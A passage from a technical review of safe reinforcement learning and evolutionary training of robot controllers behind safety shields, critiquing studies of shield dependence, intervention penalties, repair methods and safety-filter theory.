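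Hamilton and colleagues attribute the difference between dependent and independent agents to the random seed, citing the large standard deviation in success (0.47, with a mean of 0.34). But this standard deviation can't show whether the agents differ, because any set of successes and failures with a mean of 0.34 has the same one. It would be 0.47 if each of the ten agents succeeded about a third of the time, and also if about a third of them always succeeded and the rest always failed.

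Other results in the study do support a large role for chance. The first column of the table contains four groups of ten agents, all trained without a shield on what should be the same task, yet their success rates with the shield off range from 0.20 to 0.47. With 1,000 test episodes per group, variation between episodes would typically account for only 0.01 or 0.02, so the agents themselves must differ. Small gaps between cells, such as 0.34 against 0.27, therefore mean little.

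The paper also reports that dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC. But the SAC agents rarely docked even with the shield on, so their success rate could hardly fall when it was off. Their returns did fall, for example from an average of 0.5 to −49 in 2D docking with the implicit switching shield and no penalty.

### Later results

In 2026, Gadipudi and colleagues separated two causes of failure. In their hardest setting, three robots crossed an arena with four obstacles. When the algorithm learned only from the actions the robots executed, the share of episodes with a collision without the shield fell from 98 to 8 per cent. This suggests that most of the failures came from crediting unsafe proposals with the results of the shield's corrections. But with 16 robots in the arena, every episode had a collision, because the training data contained no crowded near-collisions.

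Policies trained behind a shield can also do well without it, though success in a simple scene may not carry over to a crowded one. *CBF-RL* (2025) combines a safety filter during training with a reward for respecting the same limits, and reports that the policy internalises them. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a runtime filter. Gadipudi and colleagues tested their own implementation of *CBF-RL* as a rival to their method. With one robot, collisions occurred in at most 4 per cent of episodes, which agrees with the original claim. With three robots and four obstacles, the rate was 44 per cent for policies with local sensing, and those robots reached only 11 per cent of their goals.

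### What carries over to evolution

All these measurements come from policies trained by gradient methods, so the percentages can't be used as estimates for evolved controllers. Some of the mechanisms apply to them more than others.

Active use should carry over most directly, because it requires only that dependent policies get higher shielded fitness. The full-acceleration controller would win its tournaments regardless of how the search produced it. But PPO discounts later rewards, which favours acting quickly even when the task doesn't reward speed. A genetic algorithm that adds up undiscounted rewards lacks this bias, so active use of this kind should be weaker unless the fitness function rewards speed.

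Passive loss may be worse in evolution because weights drift randomly when they don't affect fitness. But evolution avoids the critic errors that Gadipudi and colleagues blame for much of soft actor-critic's failure. At least in its usual form, it can't use their remedy of learning from executed actions, because selection uses only total scores.

Relying on total scores also weakens the signal from a penalty. Hamilton and colleagues deducted 0.001 points for each intervention in the docking tasks, and PPO received the deduction at the step where the intervention occurred. The 2D agents trained without a penalty behind the implicit switching shield needed about 137 interventions per episode, so the penalty would lower their scores by 0.137 points. The standard deviation of their returns between episodes was 0.39. If evolution compared such a policy with an equally good one that needed no interventions,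 the second would win only about 60 per cent of single-episode tournaments, though selection could still favour it over many generations.

Because chance affects whether a policy comes to depend on the shield, experimenters learn much more from testing one controller from each of 30 separate searches than from testing all 30 members of one final population. The members of one population may all descend from one recent ancestor, so if one of them depends on the shield, the others probably do too.

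## The direct experiment: genetic algorithms trained behind safety mechanisms

The closest study to these measurements for evolved networks is the 2023 work on "self-preserving genetic algorithms" by Robinette and colleagues. They evolved small networks behind either a masking shield or a switching shield (which they call run time assurance) and compared them with networks trained by PPO behind the same shields. They believed their work was the first to put both mechanisms inside a genetic algorithm. Sazonov and colleagues had already used switching alone in neuroevolution, evolving networks with a conventional controller ready to take over.

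### The search and the tasks

Each evolved network had one hidden layer of 16 nodes. In the cart-and-pole task, CartPole, it had four inputs and two outputs, so it had 96 weights, excluding any biases. Selection and crossover worked as in the ten-gene toy problem, with crossover cutting between hidden nodes. The mutation rate was 0.2. If that rate applied to each weight separately, about 19 of the 96 weights changed in each child on average.

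The search ended after 500 generations, or earlier if the best network's score, averaged over the last 30 generations, equalled the task's maximum. Every network in the last population then ran one more episode, and the top scorer became the final controller.

Robinette and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm with PPO on three tasks. In CartPole, the network pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for 200 steps, and the safety condition keeps the cart within a set distance of the centre. They tried six distances from 1.5 down to 0.25. In FrozenLake, the network crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without stepping into a hole, on grids of 8, 16 and 32 squares a side. In Knapsack, the network fills a bag with items of different weights and values, and exceeding the weight limit counts as unsafe. They used versions with 5, 50 and 100 kinds of item. With two shields for each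 of the 12 versions, they made 24 comparisons.

### Two rules for charging penalties

The switching shield penalized a network when the backup controller took over. The masking shield penalized it whenever the mask forbade at least one action, even if the network would not have chosen it.

Suppose the cart is close to the right-hand limit, where pushing right is unsafe and pushing left is safe. One network would push left and another would push right. The switching shield leaves the first network's action unchanged, but replaces the second's and deducts the penalty from its score. With masking, both networks push left and receive the same penalty, so their scores for this step are equal, as they would be with no penalty.

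The masking rule still affects selection, because networks that keep the cart near the centre never enter a state with a forbidden action and so avoid the penalty. But if every controller has to pass through such states, for example because the only route across the lake runs beside a hole, the rule gives no advantage to networks that would choose the safe move by themselves.

Robinette and colleagues suggest that masking also makes safe actions more likely after the mask is removed, because training updates the network's parameters to reflect the action it took. This explanation applies to gradient methods such as PPO, but a genetic algorithm makes no such update. A network's children therefore inherit its preference for a forbidden action unless crossover or mutation changes it.

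The paper doesn't give the penalty sizes. They varied between environments, came from a simple grid search, and were the same for both algorithms.

### Results behind the two shields

The table gives the results for the tightest CartPole limit, the largest lake and the two larger Knapsack versions. Returns and safe actions are averages over 500 test episodes, and training times are over five random seeds.

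| Task (highest score) | Shield | Return, genetic algorithm | Safe actions, genetic algorithm | Return, PPO | Training time, genetic algorithm | Training time, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, limit 0.25 (200) | Switching | 158.5 | 96.1% | 199.9 | 13 s | 150 s |
| CartPole, limit 0.25 (200) | Masking | 200 | 100% | 200 | 132 s | 156 s |
| FrozenLake, 32×32 (1) | Switching | 0.54 | 100% | 0 | 55 s | 20,273 s |
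| FrozenLake, 32×32 (1) | Masking | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 | 20 s | 5,323 s |
| Knapsack, 50 items (103) | Switching | 95 | 100% | 102 | 51 s | 15,493 s |
| Knapsack, 50 items (103) | Masking | 94 | 100% | 103 | 21 s | 458 s |
| Knapsack, 100 items (104) | Switching | 99 | 100% | 99 | 55 s | 17,245 s |
| Knapsack, 100 items (104) | Masking | 104 | 100% | 104 | 32 s | 2,285 s |

Genetic algorithms can produce good controllers behind a shield. With masking, the evolved networks reached the highest possible score in all six CartPole versions and on all three lakes. In most of the 24 comparisons, they scored about as well as PPO or better.

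Of the 48 safety percentages in the study, 47 are 100 and the other is the 96.1 in the table. Robinette and colleagues' conclusion that masking gives higher percentages of safe actions than switching therefore rests on one controller. A controller can also score 100 without completing the task. On the largest lake, the PPO controller trained behind the switching shield never stepped into a hole and never reached the goal.

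Chance may explain much of the difference between the shields in CartPole. Robinette and colleagues trained with five seeds but tested only the controllers from one, picked at random. The 500 episodes show how one controller's score varies with its starting state, but not how much the evolved controllers vary between training runs. The results for switching suggest that chance mattered. The evolved controllers scored 199.7 with a limit of 1.0, 166.5 with 0.75, 199.9 with 0.5 and 158.5 with 0.25. If tighter limits were the main cause of the low scores, the controller at 0.5 should have done worse than the one at 0.75.

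The choice of the final controller adds to the uncertainty because the networks are compared on only one episode each, so one that often drops the pole early can still be chosen.

At the 0.25 limit, evolution also took about ten times as long with masking as with switching, so the masked population may have had more generations to improve. The penalty rule could be one reason for the longer search. With masking, a network earns a perfect score only if it gets through the whole episode without entering any state in which the mask forbids an action, and the search can't stop early until the best network has done this for 30 generations in a row. But some of the extra time may come from calculating the mask at each step, and the paper doesn't report how many generations each search used.

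### Does a random backup hamper learning?

Robinette and colleagues give a different reason for preferring masking. A masked network still picks the permitted item it scores highest. In Knapsack, their backup controller instead chooses at random among the permitted options, so the network can't use what it has learned about the items when the backup takes over. The researchers suggest that this may explain why neither algorithm found the best solution to the 50-item version behind the switching shield.

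The explanation is plausible, since random replacement also adds noise to fitness, but the 50-item results hardly support it. The genetic algorithm scored 94 with masking and 95 with switching, and PPO scored 103 and 102. The 100-item results support it much better, because both algorithms scored 104 with masking and 99 with switching. The results from the largest lake would also support it if the backup there moved at random, but the paper doesn't specify this.

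### Was the shield on during the tests?

The paper doesn't say whether the 500 test episodes ran with the shield on, and this changes the meaning of the 96.1 per cent.

If the shield was off, the network itself kept the cart within 0.25 of the centre in 96.1 per cent of steps, which leaves about six steps outside in an episode of average length. The network would then be mostly safe by itself, though less safe than the PPO controller, which kept the cart within that range in every step.

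If the shield was on, the 96.1 per cent figure measures a failure of the shield and doesn't show how the network behaves by itself. A working shield would have kept the cart inside the limit throughout. This one can fail because it checks only the next state. Suppose the cart is 1 cm inside the limit and moving outwards at 1 m/s, with a decision every 0.02 seconds and pushes that accelerate it at 10 m/s². It will travel about 2 cm before the next decision, and the choice of push changes that by only 2 mm either way. Both pushes take it over the limit, so the backup controller can't prevent the violation.

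The paper contains mixed hints about whether the safety mechanisms were on during testing. Its plots of the cart's position show a PPO controller, trained with masking at a limit of 1.25, leaving the safe range during a test, which is easier to explain if the mask was off. The results list the same controller as 100.0 per cent safe, but with up to 100,000 steps in 500 episodes, a few dozen unsafe ones would disappear in the rounding. Robinette and colleagues also write of controllers "trained with" each mechanism when they compare safety, as if the mechanism was used only in training.

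The lake results suggest the opposite. On the 32×32 grid, the evolved controller trained with switching had an average return of 0.54 and no recorded steps into a hole. A controller that often misses the goal would probably fall into some holes without a shield, while a shield that turns it back could leave it wandering safely until time runs out.

This ambiguity also affects the best results. Several evolved CartPole controllers had an average return of 200.0, the maximum for 200 steps. If the shield was off, their perfect safety record shows that they didn't rely on it in those episodes. If it was on and the reported returns include penalties, the controllers must have incurred almost none, which also suggests they didn't rely on it. But if it was on and the returns leave penalties out, a controller could have needed constant correction and still scored 200. The lake results make this last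 possibility hard to dismiss. With masking, the evolved controller crossed the largest grid with a return of exactly 1.0, although it presumably passed beside a hole at some point and should have lost some return for it.

Even if controllers evolved on CartPole stay safe without the safety mechanism, the result might not carry over to harder tasks. A network that balances the pole near the centre keeps the cart well away from a limit of 1.5, so it may become safe just by getting better at balancing. However, Robinette and colleagues found that controllers trained with tighter limits kept the cart closer to the centre, so the limits and penalties did influence what evolved, at least with masking.

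### The 55-fold saving in training time

The study's main result is that the genetic algorithm trained 55 times faster than PPO on average. This figure is the geometric mean of six average speedups, one for each combination of task and shield, which range from 3.2 for CartPole with masking to 1,178 for FrozenLake with switching. The geometric mean of the 24 individual comparisons is lower, about 32, because CartPole accounts for half of them.

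Much of the saving in training time comes from PPO's slowness behind the switching shield. On the smallest lake, PPO needed about five hours with switching and less than two minutes with masking, while the genetic algorithm took under ten seconds with either. On average across the three tasks, the genetic algorithm was about 167 times faster than PPO with switching and 18 times faster with masking. In one CartPole version with masking, the genetic algorithm was slightly slower.

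The algorithms also stopped under different conditions. PPO had to reach the target with its average score, while the genetic algorithm only needed its best network to reach it in each generation. If every network in a population of 30 has a one-in-five chance of a perfect episode, at least one will almost certainly be perfect in any given generation, and the chance of this happening in 30 generations in a row is about 96 per cent. The search would then stop with networks that fail four times out of five, whereas PPO would have to continue training a policy that unreliable. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge the difference and defend it by arguing that mutation produces poor networks in every generation, which would lower a population average.

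The two methods also used different networks, because PPO kept the default architecture of its software library. For expensive hardware, the number of trials matters more than training time, since each trial wears the robot and risks a crash. The paper doesn't report how many episodes or simulated steps each algorithm used.

### The missing comparisons

The study shows that evolution behind a shield can work. But all four combinations of algorithm and shield included a penalty, so it can't show what evolution does when interventions carry no penalty. Robinette and colleagues also didn't run the on/off test, so they didn't measure how much the evolved policies depend on the shield.

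It also has no genetic algorithm trained without a shield for comparison, so one can't tell whether the shield helped or hindered the search. The original motive was to protect hardware during training, but the percentages of safe actions come from the tests. The paper doesn't report how many unsafe actions the shields prevented or let through while the populations evolved.

There has been little follow-up work so far. A short companion piece from the same conference, *DEMO* (2023), describes a live comparison of the genetic algorithm and PPO with masking and a CartPole limit of 0.75. It extends the test episodes from 200 steps to 1,000, which can reveal slow drift that a short test would miss. A cart that drifts 2 mm per step is only 0.4 m from its starting point after 200 steps but passes 0.75 m after 375. Robinette's website lists the study and the demonstration but no sequel, and her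 later papers there concern malware detection and hidden information in images.

The missing experiment would take little computing time. With the switching shield, one CartPole search took 11 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor. At that speed, 30 searches with the penalty and 30 without it would take about 13 minutes, and each final controller could then run with the shield on and off.

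## Ways to make selection see the shield's interventions

The shield's interventions are easy to record, but the experimenter still has to decide how the record should affect selection. Experimenters usually apply an intervention penalty, as Robinette and colleagues did in their runs. The form of the penalty determines which controllers receive different fitness scores.

### Fixed and proportional penalties

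A fixed penalty subtracts the same charge for every intervention. A proportional penalty subtracts a weight times the size of the correction, which is the distance between the proposed and executed actions. These are the scores in the ledge example with projection to 9 m:

| Penalty | θ = 8 | θ = 9 | θ = 11 | θ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Fixed, 1 point | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
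| Fixed, 5 points | 8 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Proportional, 1 point per metre | 8 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Proportional, 5 points per metre | 8 | 9 | −1 | −21 |

Fixed and proportional penalties both break the tie between the 9 m and 11 m controllers. A fixed penalty lowers the plateau but leaves it flat, so selection can't guide a population spread between 12 m and 15 m until a mutation lands at 9 m or below. A proportional penalty turns the plateau into a slope, so any mutation towards the limit raises the score. If the fixed penalty is below 1 point or the proportional weight is below 0.5, the 11 m controller still wrongly ranks above the 8 m one.

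For an evolution strategy with σ = 1, a fixed charge of c points works like a backup controller that costs c points, so the slope of the average score is again

J′(θ) = Φ(9 − θ) − cφ(9 − θ).

With a proportional weight w, every copy already beyond the limit loses more as the cloud moves forward, so the slope is

J′(θ) = Φ(9 − θ) − w(1 − Φ(9 − θ)).

The search comes to rest where the slope is zero.

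| Penalty | Resting point | Copies that trigger the shield there | Slope at 12 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 1 point | 9.3 m | 62% | −0.003 |
| Fixed, 5 points | 7.7 m | 10% | −0.02 |
| Proportional, 1 point per metre | 9.0 m | 50% | −1.0 |
| Proportional, 5 points per metre | 8.0 m | 17% | −5.0 |

A proportional weight of about 3 would stop the search at 8.31 m, where it stopped without a shield, and no copy would fall on the way. The fixed penalty keeps a search that starts below the limit from going far beyond it but, as the last column shows, hardly pulls back one that is already at 12 m.

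The ledge example exaggerates this weakness because it has only one decision. In a rollout of 200 steps, a controller with 59 interventions is penalized less than one with 60, so a fixed penalty per intervention can guide selection if mutations remove interventions a few at a time. It still does not reward making a violation smaller.

The proportional penalty depends more on the type of shield. With the backup controller that drives 5 m, a proposal of 9.1 m is only 0.1 m too long, but the correction is 4.1 m, so the penalty mostly measures how far the backup's action is from the limit. With discrete actions, such as pushing a cart left or right, there may be no meaningful distance between actions, so a fixed penalty is the simplest choice.

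A penalty can also reduce the number of rollouts needed to rank policies reliably. In the earlier example of the careful and careless robots, the careless one loses 4 points to an override in half of its episodes, so the average gap is 2 points and a reliable ranking takes 138 episodes each. If each episode with an override contains one intervention, a penalty of 20 points per intervention raises the average gap to 12 points and reduces the number of episodes to 7 each.

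In theory, with even a tiny penalty for corrections, the best policy behind a projection shield never needs correction. Replacing each corrected proposal in any policy with its correction leaves the robot's movement unchanged and removes the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) make a similar argument in *Safety Filtering While Training*, but add that in practice the penalty's weight affects the result and nothing guarantees a safe policy. The network has to be able to compute the corrections itself, and the search has to find network weights that do so.

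### Results from gradient-trained policies

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained PPO policies to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight that reached slightly beyond the permitted area. A safety filter, which works like a projection shield, corrected the actions. The penalty for each correction was a weight times its squared size, so large corrections were penalized disproportionately more than small ones. They trained five policies for each weight and tested them from 100 starting points. The highest possible return was 250, and the returns below exclude the penalty.

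| Penalty weight | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return with the filter on | 212.6 | 214.1 | 210.7 | 202.4 |
| Return with the filter off | 11.2 | 31.2 | 210.7 | 202.3 |

An experimenter who chose the weight by shielded return would pick 1 and get policies that lose 85 per cent of their return without the filter. Raising the weight to 10 removes that loss on average and lowers the shielded return by less than 2 per cent. However, the unfiltered returns at this weight varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50.

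A policy can earn a high return without the filter and still be unsafe. At every weight, the trained policies still broke the limits when the filter was off, although larger weights led to fewer violations. On a real drone with the filter on, raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered the return by about 3 per cent and made the commands 23 per cent smoother by the researchers' measure.

Markgraf and colleagues also penalised the squared correction, and found that the effect depended heavily on the task. The table compares results without the penalty and with a penalty weight of 2 for TD3, a gradient-based algorithm with a deterministic policy. They tested policies from seven training runs with the shield on.

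| Task | Interventions per episode | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilising a quadrotor | 194 → 46 | −49.4 → −42.8 |
| Managing a building's energy | 17.2 → 0 | −16.1 → −20.9 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.01 → 0 | −11.5 → −45.5 |
| Steering round obstacles | 84 → 97 | −34.2 → −48.1 |

On the quadrotor, the penalty reduced interventions by three quarters and improved the return. Markgraf and colleagues point out that safety and performance go together in this task because the quadrotor's target position lies inside the safe set.

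In the obstacle task, an obstacle always blocks the direct route and the best safe path runs close to it. There, the penalty increased interventions and lowered return, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of balancing the two aims. Squaring may have contributed, because a policy that exceeds the limit very slightly at every step triggers many interventions but incurs almost no penalty.

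Neither study compared these results with those from a constant penalty. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work on electricity demand in which proportional penalties often performed better than constant ones or none. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say the squared correction worked best in their trials, but their tables do not include the alternatives.

### How large penalties produce timid controllers

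In the pendulum and energy tests, too large a penalty made the policies worse at their tasks. The shield never intervened in those tests at a weight of 2, so the lower returns can't come from the penalties themselves. With a second algorithm, A2C, a weight of 0.5 raised the pendulum return from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 gave only −156.

Penalising interventions can favour controllers that do nothing, especially early in the search, when avoiding interventions is easier than doing the task. Suppose a robot earns one point per metre, and a typical early controller drives 8 m and triggers the shield 20 times. If the penalty is above 0.4 points per intervention, this controller scores lower than one that stands still and never triggers the shield. Once motionless controllers fill the population, a mutant that starts to move will probably trigger the shield before it can steer well, so selection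 removes it. An experimenter can try to avoid this by starting with a small penalty and raising it once the population can do the task.

The effect of increasing the penalty further depends on the selection method. In the ledge example, once a fixed penalty exceeds 9 points, every safe controller beats every unsafe one in a tournament with exact scores, so a larger penalty changes nothing. With an evolution strategy that uses raw scores, the stopping point keeps moving back from the limit as the penalty grows. At a penalty of 50 points, it is 6.55 m, almost 2.5 m short of the limit.

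### Counting interventions as a separate objective

A penalty requires the experimenter to decide how many points to deduct for each intervention. Multi-objective evolution avoids this by recording the task score and the number of interventions separately. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Pareto ranking puts the controllers that no other controller dominates in the first rank, sets them aside, and repeats the process on the rest to form each later rank.

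Suppose controller A scores 100 with 12 interventions, B scores 96 with 3, C scores 90 with none, and D scores 92 with 5. B dominates D because it has a higher score and fewer interventions. No controller dominates A, B or C, so those three share the first rank and D falls to the second. The population keeps controllers with different trade-offs between score and interventions, and the experimenter can choose among them at the end.

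In the ledge example, this ranking breaks the harmful tie between the 9 m and 11 m controllers. They cover the same distance, but only the 11 m controller needs the shield, so the 9 m controller dominates it. The ranking doesn't decide between the 8 m and 11 m controllers, because the 8 m controller needs no help but the 11 m controller goes further. The method also fills part of the population with controllers that nobody wants. Early in a search, a motionless controller stays in the first rank until another one moves without triggering the shield.

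If the experimenter knows how many interventions are acceptable, a constraint is more direct. With a limit of four per episode, any controller within the limit beats any controller over it. Two controllers within the limit are compared on task score, and if both are over it, the one with fewer interventions wins. B then beats C, and both beat A and D. A strict limit can make controllers timid again, because if the whole population exceeds it, selection favors only fewer interventions.

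Both methods count interventions, and the count can be a poor measure of danger. Recording the total size of the corrections helps when that size reflects the danger. Both methods are common in evolutionary optimisation, but Robinette and colleagues and Sazonov and colleagues all combined everything into one score, so their experiments don't show how well a separate objective works behind a shield.

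### Writing corrections back into the genome

Evolutionary optimisation can also repair candidates that break a constraint. For example, if a genome lists items to pack and the bag is too heavy, a repair procedure removes items until the weight is acceptable, and the algorithm scores the repaired bag. In Lamarckian repair, the shorter list replaces the genome, so offspring inherit the correction. In Baldwinian repair, the genome keeps the original list and only its score reflects the repair. A shield without an intervention penalty performs Baldwinian repair on actions.

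Whitley, Gordon and Mathias (1994), in *Lamarckian Evolution, the Baldwin Effect and Function Optimization*, compared the two approaches on mathematical test functions, using local search in place of repair. The Lamarckian version was often very fast, but on some functions it got stuck at a local optimum while the Baldwinian version found the global one. On packing problems, Ishibuchi, Kaige and Narukawa (2005) found that Baldwinian repair did better than Lamarckian repair, and both did better than a penalty.

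Despite these results, Baldwinian repair may not be best for shielded controllers, because a controller's uncorrected proposals matter if the shield is ever off or fails. In a packing problem, the user keeps the repaired bag, so faults in the original list don't matter.

Lamarckian repair is easy in the ledge example, where the genome is the action and the algorithm can replace 11 with 9. A network's genome contains weights, so if a shield overrides 20 of 200 proposals, the algorithm has to find new weights that produce the 20 corrections and leave the other 180 proposals roughly unchanged. Each repaired genome needs an extra training step, usually gradient descent on the recorded observations and executed actions. The new weights may also lead the robot into states that the record doesn't cover.

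Projection adds a further problem because its corrections lie on the boundary of the safe set, where a small fitting error can make a proposal unsafe again. Markgraf and colleagues tested a related method for gradient learning that pulls each unsafe proposal towards its correction. They note that it can move proposals no further than the boundary. In the obstacle task with TD3, it cut interventions from 82 to about 42 per episode. On the quadrotor, it left at least 170 at every weight tested, compared with 200 without it.

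Training on substituted actions can also fail completely. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum using two gradient-based algorithms, DDPG and TRPO. In one version, a backup controller replaced each unsafe action the network proposed, and the algorithm learned from the replacement. In the other, the algorithm learned from the unsafe action itself, with a large penalty, and the episode ended. The researchers then tested each network from 1,000 starting states for up to 500 steps, stopping at the first unsafe proposal. The networks trained on replacements proposed an unsafe action in every test, after about 15 steps on average, while those trained with penalties proposed none.

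This seems to conflict with the results of Gadipudi and colleagues, whose robots collided far less often after learning from executed actions. Different shields may explain this, since a projected action stays as close as possible to the proposed one, while a backup controller's action can be very different. The algorithms also matter. TRPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that such algorithms need the original proposal to be recorded. But DDPG doesn't have this requirement, and it also failed. Ending the episode may also have helped the penalised networks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

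### Scoring the proposals that the shield rejected

Phan and colleagues use these penalised proposals to retrain a network while it is in service. While a backup controller runs the machine, the network keeps proposing actions that don't reach it. At each step, a simulator predicts what the network's proposed action would have done over one step, and the training algorithm learns from that prediction. The network regains control when the system is far enough from danger.

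They tested this on a simulated rover that drove to a target past 12 obstacles. After five million steps of initial training with DDPG, they ran it from 10,000 starting points. The backup took over in 456 runs, which provided about 71,000 retraining updates. They then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points:

| | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
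|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unsafe proposal | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Three million further steps of ordinary training improved the network less than these 71,000 updates. Retraining therefore seems to work best when it concentrates on situations where the network fails. But the obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the results don't show how well the improvement carries over to a new course.

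A genetic algorithm can't learn from a single simulated step, but it can include the result in fitness. For the rover, the simulated consequence amounted to a fixed penalty of 20,000 points for each unsafe proposal. This is useful because the penalty still applies while the backup is in control, when the network's proposals would otherwise not affect its fitness.

With a reliable simulator, an experimenter can also run whole episodes with the shield off and mix the two scores:

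F(θ) = (1 − λ)F_S(θ) + λF₀(θ),

where λ is the weight of unshielded fitness. In the ledge example, any λ above one ninth puts the 8 m controller ahead of the 11 m one again. But 11 and 15 still tie, because both fall without the shield and earn nothing. The mixture restores the correct ranking across the ledge but no slope beyond it.

The extra rollouts can reduce the total number of episodes needed. Four unshielded episodes per policy ranked the careful and careless robots as reliably as 138 shielded ones. The rollouts help less at the start of a search, when nearly every controller crashes and scores zero, so it makes sense to raise λ later. Any error in the simulator also affects their results, and running them on physical hardware would cause the accidents the shield is meant to prevent. Phan and colleagues used only gradient-based learning, and the evolutionary studies of shields tested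 neither method.

### Training the limits into the policy

A navigation experiment in *CBF-RL* measures how much the training filter and the safety reward each help a policy that later runs without the filter. The filter, a form of projection, limits a robot's speed toward the nearest obstacle to a fixed multiple of the remaining distance. If the multiple is 1 per second and the obstacle is 2 m away, the limit is 2 m/s. Only one such condition applies at a time, so a short formula gives the correction, and the filter is fast enough for thousands of parallel simulations. That speed would suit evolution too.

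The safety reward has two parts, both of which are zero for a safe proposal. The first subtracts the amount by which the proposal breaks the condition, so approaching at 3 m/s in this example costs 1 point. The second part is

exp(−‖a − ã‖²/σ²) − 1,

where a is the proposed velocity, ã the filtered one and σ a scale, here 0.5 m/s. It behaves like a squared penalty for small corrections but never falls below −1. In the example, it subtracts another 0.98 points. The researchers then multiply the sum by 100.

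They trained PPO policies with and without each component and tested them in 1,000 random environments. Success meant reaching the goal without a collision.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The two policies trained with the filter look equally good while it is on, but when it is off, the one trained without the safety reward does worse than a policy that never had a filter. The reward accounts for nearly all the improvement, since adding the filter gains only 0.8 points, which is within the random error of 1,000 tests. The filter also prevented violations during training and made learning faster. It may make the policy more robust too. When the researchers added random disturbances to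 the robot's motion in training, the policy trained with both the reward and the filter succeeded in 91.7 per cent of tests without the filter, compared with 87.6 per cent for the policy trained with the reward alone.

An experimenter could add the same safety reward to an evolved controller's fitness, though its signal would be weaker as part of a total score. The method also needs a formula for the distance to danger, which may cover only part of the problem. For the stair-climbing humanoid robot, the researchers used the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. This formula covers a toe hitting the step, but not a foot slipping off it.

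## Judging and deploying a policy that was selected behind a shield

If the shield is never removed, an experimenter may not need penalties or safety rewards, because a policy that depends on the shield never has to act without it and only their combined performance matters. Relying on this can be risky because people switch shields off, loosen them or move them to other machines, and some shields are based on a wrong model from the start.

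### The case for a permanent shield

The main theoretical support for keeping the shield on comes from Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They prove that training with a safety filter and keeping the same filter in use afterwards sacrifices no performance compared with picking the best policy among all those that never reach a failure state, which no practical algorithm can do directly. If a policy's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible there, then the policy and filter together are safe, and their return is within ε of the best safe policy's.

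The theorem requires a perfect filter. Let Ω* be the largest safe set, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every next state it can lead to is also in Ω*. A perfect filter φ meets two conditions in every state s of Ω*:

- φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a
- φ(s, a) = a for every safe proposal a

The first condition makes the filter reliable, and the second makes it permissive by ruling out false alarms. With such a filter, a policy can get any safe action executed by proposing it, and can never get an unsafe one executed. The equations for the best achievable return from each state are therefore the same whether one searches over all proposals or only over the safe actions. Because later rewards are discounted, these equations have only one solution, so the best achievable return is also the same. The proof also assumes that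 every episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter don't change over time.

In the ledge example, the shield is imperfect because it cuts longer drives to 9 m, although the vehicle can safely go 10 m. This safety margin lowers the best achievable fitness by 10 per cent, from 10 to 9. A perfect shield would allow every drive up to 10 m. The action it substitutes for longer drives affects the fitness landscape but not the theorem, since the best policy can propose 10 m itself.

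The result about returns holds however the policy was found, so it covers evolved policies. It gives no bound on how unsafe the policy is without its filter, and neither does the equivalence that Markgraf and colleagues proved for projection.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks, with five random seeds each. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a backup policy, and accepted the action only if the car could stop safely. It allowed no violations during training. A second filter used a trained network to predict whether the action was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two unfiltered methods. With either filter, the final return matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The first rejects any action from which its backup can't recover within 100 steps, even if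 a better backup could, but it was evidently permissive enough for these tasks.

### Training with the filter that will stay on

If the filter is going to stay on, there is good evidence for training with it. *Turning Safety into Competence* compared its policy with four rivals that had trained without a filter, then gave the rivals the same filter at deployment. In one version of the simulated touchdown game, an attacking robot has to reach a line before time runs out and a defender tries to stop it. Arrows show the effect of adding the filter to policies trained without it:

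| Training method | Games won | Games without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% → 46.0% | 69.7% → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% → 41.6% | 68.9% → 76.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0% → 49.5% | 67.6% → 75.7% |
| Limit on expected violations | 22.3% → 30.6% | 46.9% → 71.4% |

Three of the four rivals won fewer games with the filter than without it. In a symmetric version of the game, the filter changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. The researchers explain that the rivals kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter kept interrupting them.

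*FAITH* reports a similar result for a simulated car. A policy trained without the filter's corrections had a return of 9.0 under the filter, compared with 19.2 for the original policy, which trained with them. The share of safe episodes was 98.4 per cent, compared with 100 for the original. A new policy trained from the start with the finished filter did nearly as well as the original. An experimenter who plans to keep a shield permanently therefore has good reason to evolve policies behind it, even though selection may then favour policies that need it.

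But these filters are learned approximations, and the theorem doesn't cover them, as *FAITH* acknowledges about its own controller. In the touchdown game, even the policy trained with the filter broke a safety rule in about one in eight simulated games. On a real four-legged robot playing against a person, it did so in two of ten trials as attacker and one of ten as defender.

A filter that is too weak can fail almost completely when the task rewards unsafe behaviour. In one of the *FAITH* experiments, a point moves along a line and earns the most reward outside the permitted stretch. With the filter's normal safety weight, every run that could stay inside did. When the researchers trained the filter with a quarter of that weight, only 0.01 per cent of those runs stayed inside.

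### When the shield's model is wrong

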